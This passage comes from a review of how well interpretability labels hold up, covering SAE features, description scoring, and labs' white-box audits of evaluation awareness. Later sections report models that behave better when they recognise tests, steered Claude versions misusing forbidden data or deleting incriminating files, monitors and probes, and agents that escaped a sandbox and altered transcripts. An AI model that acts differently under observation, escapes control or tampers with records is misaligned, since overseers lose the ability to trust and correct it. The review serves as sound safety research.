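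Bills and colleagues did devise a score that involves the output. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron fixed at its average)

This score gives more weight to errors that have a larger effect on the model's output, but it still doesn't test a claim about what the neuron does. If the simulator predicted every activation perfectly, the output would not change and the score would be 1, whether the neuron affected capital letters or counted sentences. The score also took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

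An output-based description needs evidence about a component's effects. EleutherAI, a research group, calculates from the weights which tokens an SAE feature directly makes more likely, and gives these to the model that writes the description. The same calculation works for neurons, and would probably identify the neuron that promotes capital letters, because the tokens it promotes most would begin with them. It could miss the sentence counter, whose output might directly affect only later layers. To find the counter, a researcher would have to change its activation and look for an effect later in the text, for example on whether the model stops after the number of sentences the user requested.

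## Sparse autoencoder features and their descriptions

Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe, so SAEs replace them with features. The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction in activation space for each concept. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere little with one another if only a few are in use at once. Each neuron would then contribute to many directions, which would explain why neurons are polysemantic.

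### Features compared with neurons

An SAE tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It approximates each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction of length 1, and each f is the activity of one feature, which is zero or positive. In the standard design, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activities. The penalty drives most activities to zero, so only a few features are active on each token.

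Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

Most features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used its descriptions to predict their activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. It also rated, from 0 to 3, how well the passages that activated each feature or neuron matched the description, and features again scored higher. These ratings do not measure whether a feature fires reliably on text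 that fits its description, which Templeton and colleagues found much harder to measure.

The best evidence in "Scaling Monosemanticity" comes from single features that researchers examined by hand. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not a typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and other programming errors. Forcing its activity to three times its normal maximum made the model report an error in correct code, and forcing it strongly negative made the model ignore a real bug. These tests form the kind of network of predictions that Cronbach and Meehl asked for, but nobody can repeat them by hand for millions of features.

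### Detection scoring

Most SAE descriptions therefore depend on an automatic score. Simulation, the original method for neurons, requires a prediction for every token. In detection scoring, a judge model decides only once per passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 to $8,500 with its methods, compared with about $200,000 previously.

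*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical method for describing features and scoring the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each feature based on up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated it. A second copy of the model then used the description to classify 100 new passages, 50 that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. The score was the share it classified correctly, so guessing would get 0.5.

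Such a test can give a high score to an overly broad description. For example, the invented stringed-instrument neuron has the description "musical instruments". A judge that followed this description exactly would be right on 95 per cent of the sentences that activate the neuron and 96 per cent of the rest, giving a detection score of about 0.95, although the description's precision is only 19 per cent.

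The choice of activating passages also matters. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a forum post, describes a small experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 features of Gemma 3 27B from each feature's five strongest examples. A newer Claude model then tried to recognise the next ten strongest, and its scores were close to chance. One feature's label mentioned Redbubble, an online shop, which fitted the top three examples, but the seventh was a software release note and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. According to the post, the scoring may have been faulty, and 40 features from one layer can't show how common the problem is.

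### Scores from random networks

A high detection score might also be weak evidence of what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features. The main score was a variant of detection called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words activate the feature.

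The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, while the trained network had a clearer advantage in the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector.

The control suggests that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input. Even a random network gives the word "Tuesday" the same starting vector every time, and its weights transform that vector consistently. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives the same sparse combination of the transformed directions. An SAE can therefore find a "Tuesday" feature in a random network, and a language model can describe it correctly.

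Heap and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Their measure, entropy, is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random networks, features in later layers still mostly fired on one or a few tokens.

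People who replied to the study accepted the result but disputed its importance. One commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that all three random-network features they found in the study's appendix were single-token features. The commenter also relayed a view from other interpretability researchers that the result came partly from how the study generated and scored descriptions. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture much more from trained networks than from random ones, and that average scores are a poor way to find out.

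A high score can support a label such as "the word Tuesday" but can't show that a feature represents something abstract. A supposed reasoning feature, for example, might respond to words that often accompany reasoning, such as "therefore". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a theoretical argument that SAEs may favour such cues. It proposes testing features by inserting tokens into text and by having a language model construct counterexamples.

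### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- In the first, the directions d stayed at random values, and the SAE learned only when each feature should be active.
- In the second, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at or above 0.8.
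- In the third, random weights determined what each feature responded to, and the SAE learned only the activation thresholds and the directions.

The second version performed most like the fully trained SAE. For one common type of SAE, its average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

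This baseline is less random than it sounds. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any target, so it can learn a great deal. The baseline also doesn't restrict what makes the feature active, which is what the description is about.

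The third version is a stricter test of descriptions, because its activation patterns come from random weights. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. Description scores can evidently be used to distinguish this SAE from a fully trained one, even if some random patterns are easy to describe.

Other tests separated the versions less well. One measured how well the best single feature identified a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. At one setting, the trained SAE and the one with random directions both scored 0.70, and the one with random activation patterns scored 0.65. Among 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance, so a researcher searching for the best "sentiment feature" will probably find a plausible candidate in any version.

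Small differences in scores on such tests may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, partly by rescoring the same SAE with different random seeds. Two of SAEBench's measures failed several checks, and the others varied more between runs than researchers had assumed.

### Descriptions shared by many features

A description can be accurate without identifying a single feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines 722 labelled features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. These features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features spread over many layers of both models. People had written the labels for an earlier project on circuits of SAE features,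 so automatic labelling did not cause the repetition.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits (log₂ 722). A label supplies 6.65 bits on average and leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

This collection probably exaggerates the problem of repeated labels. The fifteen most common labels, which cover 45 per cent of the features, all concern grammatical number or gender, so the project evidently focused on a narrow subject. Some repetition may also be accurate, since a model could represent plural nouns at many layers. But counting identical labels misses near duplicates such as "promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms". McCann expects automated labels to repeat even more often but did not measure them.

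In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is a problem of discriminant validity. Detection scoring can't reveal it because the random passages seldom activate similar features. McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect it. For each feature, the experimenter finds the other features that are active on the most similar set of texts. The judge then sees pairs of texts, one that activates only the labelled feature and one that activates only one of these similar features, and uses the description to rate how likely each text is to activate the labelled feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher rating to the text that does activate it.

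Suppose one feature responds to violins, another responds to trumpets, and both have the description "musical instruments". Each could get a detection score near 0.95, but the judge would have no reason to choose a sentence about violins over one about trumpets for the first feature, so the discrimination score would be about 0.5. The description "stringed instruments" would get a discrimination score close to 1 for that feature. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet run it.

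McCann also proposes an easier method, dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the description. That would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. But it would also reward a describer for rewording the label slightly each time without making it more informative.

### Features that move or stop firing

A label also depends on which SAE produced the feature. According to McCann, two 2025 studies (Paulo and Belrose; Leask and colleagues) found that SAEs trained in nominally the same way learn different sets of features. A researcher who retrains an SAE may therefore find no exact match for a feature already labelled and tested.

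Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the drop in an SAE's error slows early in training, while its directions are still close to their random starting values. If many directions never move far, that may help explain why SAEs with different starting values end up with different features.

They also showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were far more common than others, as concepts are in real text, SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Yet three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real SAEs behave similarly, failing to find a feature for a rare concept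 is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Even a feature that seems to match a concept may have arbitrary gaps. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified, a general feature stops firing on certain cases because a more specific feature covers them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. One feature appeared to fire on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

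The sparsity penalty can keep a general feature from activating on some inputs that fit its description. Suppose the model represents "begins with sta" and "is the word state" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "state" activates both. An SAE could use one feature for each direction, with a total activity of 2. Or it could use a single feature for "state" that points halfway between them, with an activity of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The "begins with sta" feature then does not activate on "state".

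Descriptions of both the general and the specific feature would score well, because random passages would rarely include the cases where the general feature fails to activate. This matters when someone treats the general feature's inactivity as evidence that the concept is absent. For example, a feature for false statements could fail to activate on a common kind of falsehood that has its own feature.

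### What happens when researchers use the labels

Anthropic researchers tested some of their labels for Claude 3 Sonnet's features by steering. When they set a transit infrastructure feature to five times its normal maximum and asked for the best way to a nearby shop, the model gave directions to walk across a bridge. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. They had labelled these features from the text that activated them, so the effects on output are independent evidence for the labels.

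In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce these findings with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They required a labelled feature to activate reliably on its concept and, when altered, to change the concept's role in the output. They reproduced basic labelling and steering, but success depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also found unusual activation patterns and had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes. Their results from Llama don't refute any particular label in Claude, but they show that a few successful demonstrations are poor evidence about labelled features in general.

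Steering is also a weaker test of a label because its effects depend on the strength used. An experimenter who tries several strengths and reports the one that produces text about bridges has given the label several chances to pass. Very high strengths may also repeat the problem with attention heads, where forcing random heads could change the answer as much as forcing labelled ones. A fair test would fix the strength in advance and compare the feature's effect with those of other features at the same strength.

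Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small as it completed sentences about two people, the task for which other researchers had mapped the name-mover circuit. Some features fired far more strongly when one name was the correct answer. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 logits, from a normal level of 3.73. But the model still chose correctly on 98 per cent of prompts with fifteen of these features removed at once. The fifteen features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations, so other features presumably carried much of the same information.

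More selective features tended to have weaker causal effects on the answer (correlation −0.56), so a researcher who chose features for their clean activation patterns would have tended to pick those that affected the answer least.

Munigety then changed the sentences, using unfamiliar content words, new names and different phrasing. The features' firing patterns could stay the same while their effects on the output became much weaker. So a label can pass a test of when a feature fires on new text and still misdescribe its effect there. A monitor that only records whether a feature fires could not detect such a change. The evidence comes from one small model and one task.

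### Training a better describer

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the descriptions by training a language model to write them from a feature's direction. They started with existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. For each new feature, the model then proposed several descriptions, a second model wrote texts to match each one, and the original network processed the texts. They trained the first model to prefer descriptions whose texts activated the feature more strongly, then repeated the process once with the improved model proposing the descriptions.

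For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measure of how well texts written from the descriptions activated the right feature rose from 33.9 per cent with Neuronpedia's default labels to 58.4 per cent. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7 per cent, so using a stronger describer also achieved much of the gain over the default. In a sample of 2,000 features, a measure of collisions, in which features with different directions have similar descriptions, fell from 15.9 per cent to 3.7 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for Claude's labels.

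The training method is biased toward descriptions that name one very effective trigger, even if they leave out everything else, because each proposal's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. One feature received a description about film titles containing the word "Hates". A text full of such titles activated the feature at 12.44, more than four times the highest value in Neuronpedia's records. The description clearly identifies something that activates the feature, but the high value doesn't show whether film titles are what usually activate it. Testing the description on ordinary passages that activate the feature, including those that activate it only weakly, would show how much the description leaves out.

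### Whether the feature or the description is at fault

Better descriptions can't help if a feature has no coherent pattern to describe. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interface for human experts to distinguish poor descriptions from incoherent features. An expert first looks for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily, as in the "sta" example. The expert then compares the passages that activate each remaining feature with descriptions by three language models. If the descriptions are poor, the expert decides whether they omit a pattern in the wording, they omit a pattern in the context, or the feature has no coherent pattern.

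Three experts used DECODE on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each labelled about a hundred by hand, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. Between 45 and 51 per cent of features had good descriptions. Most of the others were classified as having no coherent pattern, so Kim and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions are due to the SAE more often than to the describer.

The size of that category depends heavily on the classifier:

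| Expert | Features given a final category by hand | Share of these with no pattern | Share of all 16,384 with no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88 | 18% | 43% |
| Second | 85 | 24% | 45% |
| Third | 106 | 24% | 46% |

The classifier was unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared its labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had prepared with help from Claude. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the five categories, was between 0.23 and 0.29, while the experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The reference set favoured difficult cases, which may make the classifier look worse than it was. The percentages from the experts' labels are not good estimates for the whole SAE either, because the experts did not choose features at random.

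When Kim and colleagues sorted the reference features by automatic scores alone, they correctly identified only 10 per cent of the features with no coherent pattern and classified 58 per cent of those features as well explained. Anyone who keeps only high-scoring features may therefore keep many whose activating passages have nothing obvious in common.

Some features in this category may still have a function. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the category could include features best understood by their effect on the output. For example, a feature that makes the model more likely to name a capital city could fire after many unrelated passages. Retraining the SAE would be the wrong fix for such a feature.

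## Labels in laboratories' safety assessments

AI companies have begun to use labelled features as evidence about whether a model is safe. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes their tests and conclusions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, included a white-box audit, in which researchers examined the model's activations as well as its behaviour. The company believed this was the first such audit of a leading model before release.

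The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic had observed that models rarely do anything harmful after saying that a scenario is a test, so a model that recognises its tests may look safer than it is. Researchers could exclude the transcripts in which Claude mentioned a test, but this would help only if Claude mentioned every suspicion, so they looked for the same recognition in its activations.

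### How the features got their names

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of Claude saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers compared each feature's average activity between an early version and the final model. One set of prompts, the "synthetic honeypots", consisted of invented workplace scenarios that tempted Claude to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. The feature whose activity increased most on these prompts was labeled "fake or suspicious content". It also ranked first on scenarios about research sabotage, third on financial crimes and fifth on blackmail. It was not in the top ten for a sycophancy test or for ordinary chat questions.

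A language model wrote most of the labels, but people replaced the labels of some features that interested them, including this one. As evidence for the label, false statements and invented terms activated the feature strongly, and its direction raised the logits of words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". On the honeypots, the researchers measured the feature's activity only on the prompt, so Claude's own remarks about tests can't explain the increase. Anthropic gives no precision, recall or detection score for the label.

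None of the labels in the audit mentioned evaluations of AI models. The researchers picked four features that seemed relevant: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The features with the largest increases on the honeypots also included "AI refusal and cautious response language" (second) and "colons after JSON field names in schemas" (sixth). The researchers had to add their own interpretation to the label to get from "fake" to "Claude recognises a test".

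A method that uses no labels supports part of that interpretation. The researchers exaggerated the difference between an older model and the new one when choosing each token:

amplified logits = new + α × (new − old)

When α was above zero, the amplified model stated more often, and often earlier, that a honeypot was a test. Training had evidently made Claude more likely to state this, though the method can't show which features were responsible.

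### Suppressing the features

To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four above and others with labels such as "fantasy / fiction" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted Claude's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for a large effect that left the output coherent. They excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

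| Scenarios | Claude mentioned a test, normally | Misconduct, normally | Highest misconduct with a direction suppressed | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Claude mention tests less often. For most directions, Claude then misbehaved in 1 to 5 per cent of cases or not at all. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced Claude's mentions of tests by less, and Claude never misbehaved.

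A difference of eight cases in 100 against none is unlikely to be due to chance, although a difference of one or two cases could be. Ten random features are also a small sample. If a quarter of all SAE features could cause some misconduct when suppressed, ten random features would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10).

The feature for fake or suspicious content stood out more in a second experiment. Another model ran 50 longer audits, inventing a situation for each and judging how Claude behaved. Suppressing this feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects in the experiment were well outside the range for random features. In one audit, Claude normally refused to train a content filter on user data marked "Do Not Use", but with the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that this broke the policy. In most of the new misconduct,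 Claude went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own.

Suppressing the features alters the model, so the researchers also checked whether the features' normal activity predicted behaviour. They had an earlier version of Claude respond ten times to each honeypot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features' activity predicted misconduct only weakly, and even more weakly when measured on the prompt alone. For the prompt-only comparison, the 1,000 responses also provide fewer than 1,000 independent data points, because all ten responses to a prompt share the same prompt activity.

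### Tests, fiction or suspicion

The feature might help Claude notice wrongdoing rather than recognize a test. It promotes "fraud" and "suspicious", and the honeypots involve falsified records and hidden payments. In that case, suppressing it would cause misconduct even if Claude's belief about whether the scenario was real did not change.

Anthropic considered a similar possibility, that the directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thought it unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the features' examples did not suggest ethics. The first reason is a reasonable defence of the directions made from prompt pairs. The second is a weaker defence of the SAE features, because it uses the researchers' reading of the features to support that same reading, and because the word "fraud" has moral connotations.

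The feature could also represent a general doubt about whatever the prompt contains. In that case, Claude would become more gullible without it, which fits the compliance seen in the audits. The sycophancy questions are also a test, but the feature was not among those that increased most on them. This is better explained by a feature for fabricated material than by one for tests in general, unless Claude failed to recognise those questions as a test. An experimenter could distinguish these two explanations by measuring the feature on a forged receipt in an otherwise genuine conversation, and on an openly announced exam that contains nothing fake.

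Fiction is harder to rule out as an explanation for the set as a whole. Suppressing a feature labelled "fantasy / fiction" also made Claude mention tests less often, so that effect doesn't distinguish a representation of tests from one of stories. The methods agree partly because the researchers found some of the later features by looking for ones that pointed the same way as the prompt-pair directions. But they had found the feature for fake or suspicious content separately, so the resemblance between its effects in the audits and those of the fictional-versus-real direction is convergent evidence.

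Anthropic also acknowledged that suppression might have damaged Claude's reasoning. When Claude misbehaved in honeypots, it usually discussed first whether it should, but in one case it deleted incriminating files without doing so. The random features are a weak control for this explanation, because most of them probably have little to do with the scenarios. Better controls would be features that are just as active on the honeypots but concern something irrelevant, such as business emails.

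### From the label to a verdict

Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids misconduct partly because it recognises tests, and that this explains some, but not all, of its improvement over earlier models. Even when researchers suppressed the directions labelled as test awareness, the final model behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. This result is reassuring about real use only if the suppression removed most of Claude's awareness of being tested. The researchers could confirm that Claude mentioned tests less often, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, which was why they had begun the audit.

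They also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, and took this as some evidence against strategic deception. They warned that the experiments were "far from airtight". Comparing two versions of a model would miss a deception feature that was equally active in both, and the SAE might not have learned any deception feature.

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Apollo's doubt did not depend on any label, and neither did Anthropic's decision to withhold the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic explained that it withheld them because Haiku often identified the scenarios as tests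 and probably recognised them as tests even when it did not write this down.

Readers outside the company soon gave the labels a broader meaning. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarised the audit as finding features "related to evaluations". Hua was also working with models trained to act differently under evaluation. These models could test the method better, because researchers know in advance how the models should behave once they no longer recognise a test.

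Results like these help support larger claims. As one step in its argument, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes from the company's alignment assessment, which included the Sonnet 4.5 audit, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is unlikely. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, rather than a reading of their features.

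### Translating activations into text

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into text and back without a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model they want to study, a verbalizer that writes the text and a reconstructor that works from it. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, so training rewards accurate reconstruction instead:

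variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to describe what a model reading a given text must be "thinking about". The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating these summaries, which are guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

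The descriptions also contain invented content. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Statements about a text's general theme were more often true than names or quotations, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable, so the researchers give more weight to both kinds.

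They could test these rules only on statements they could check against the original text, which excludes statements such as "the model suspects a test". Repetition may also be weaker evidence for such statements, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and could lead the verbalizer to the same mistake.

### Measuring unspoken awareness

Anthropic used these autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and had a grader read their descriptions. They counted a response as aware if any of its 50 descriptions indicated a test. The share of responses counted as aware exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. The grader agreed with human readers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions, but this agreement shows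 only that the grader read the descriptions as people would.

The researchers checked the measure by varying how likely Claude should be to suspect a test. The measure was usually higher on evaluations than in real use, and it fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It also rose and fell as they steered Claude towards or away from a "testing" direction. The steering result is the weakest evidence, because the verbalizer may simply have described the direction the researchers had added.

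It is less clear that the measure captures a belief. It was positive for 26 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, takes this to mean that Claude thinks it is in a test. But one description counted as awareness stated only that the text was consistent with the "swebench task format". A model can recognise a familiar style of problem without believing that anyone is testing it. Making the prompts more realistic doesn't show which explanation is right, because it also changes the style.

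The measure also produced both false positives and false negatives. It was positive for 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Messick called this kind of error construct-irrelevant variance, because the measure responded to the topic of evaluations rather than to awareness of being in one. On the blackmail scenarios, it detected awareness less often than Claude stated it outright. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's remarks about a test could fail to mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions and warn that its percentages do not estimate how strongly Claude believes anything.

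They were similarly careful with the word "deception". In one case a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, and merely counting those mentions would have led to a more alarming conclusion than the one the researchers reached. Because the mentions appeared only at the token where Claude gave its answer, the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of SAE features suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

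### The newest card and production monitors

By November 2026, Anthropic was scoring whole transcripts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents its newest models, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum user cheema describes how the company assessed Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 had scores of 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

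This score combines two claims, that the model recognised a test and that the recognition affected its choice. A transcript in which Mythos clearly recognised a test but acted no differently would score 5 at most, so awareness could be much more common than 43 per cent. The increase could come from more awareness or from a closer connection between awareness and behaviour. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on what Mythos did. Suppression experiments had given a rough estimate for Sonnet 4.5.

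*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic is relying more on internal evidence despite such problems. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from decomposing models completely into labelled parts and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

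OpenAI also uses internal evidence as one layer among several. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose lowest layer is activation probes, which are classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. Above them are a model that reviews behaviour, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. A probe's label matters less here because an alarm leads to further review rather than a verdict. The higher layers can catch cases the probes miss only if they also examine activity that the probes did not flag.

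Outside investigators have had less access to this kind of evidence. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated on site, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report, and that METR could not query the main model involved. METR also found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, which gives investigators a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes.

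### The case for imperfect labels

The laboratories' approach can work even if some labels are wrong, because researchers can test the explanations that labels suggest in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user long before the model switched languages. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Those examples are evidence of the fault even if many details in the descriptions were invented.

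Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the approach on a problem with a known answer, giving an auditing agent a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader. Agents with the newer autoencoder could find this root cause without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success in any version of the test, so the result supports the newer autoencoder more than labelled features.

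Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar view. Its December 2025 essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues for working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by results. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, cites the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an influential example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A reply to Nanda's essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggests how a rough label could help. If a model's activations indicate advanced bioengineering while it is writing a cake recipe, someone should look more closely, even if the label is sometimes wrong.

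The risk is that people will also trust the same labels when they show nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the dangers of using interpretability for safety. Combining methods reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. With Opus 4.6, Claude's responses and the autoencoder each indicated awareness that the other missed, but awareness could still go undetected if Claude didn't write about it and the autoencoder didn't describe it.

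## What the cases share and where they differ

Validity theory suggests five questions to ask about each of the seven kinds of label. In the table, "untested" means that the main studies of a label report no test that addresses the question.

| Label | Do repeats agree? | Do methods agree? | Is it separate from rivals? | Does a controlled intervention support it? | Does it hold on new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
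| Induction heads | Yes, for ablation effects | Mixed: attention agrees with weights but not with single-head ablation | Partly: few heads shared with function-vector heads, but correlated scores | Yes for copying, no for few-shot learning | Partly: same attention in the name task, different contribution |
| Retrieval heads | Yes for images, untested for text | Partly: often only about half the heads match | Not clearly from induction | Masking yes, steering no at the usual strength | Partly: 42–58% of heads hold in all five languages |
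| Name movers and other circuit roles | Mostly: 77–87% of attention-based roles | Yes for the three name movers | Little tested | Yes | Partly: the circuit fails on some sentences |
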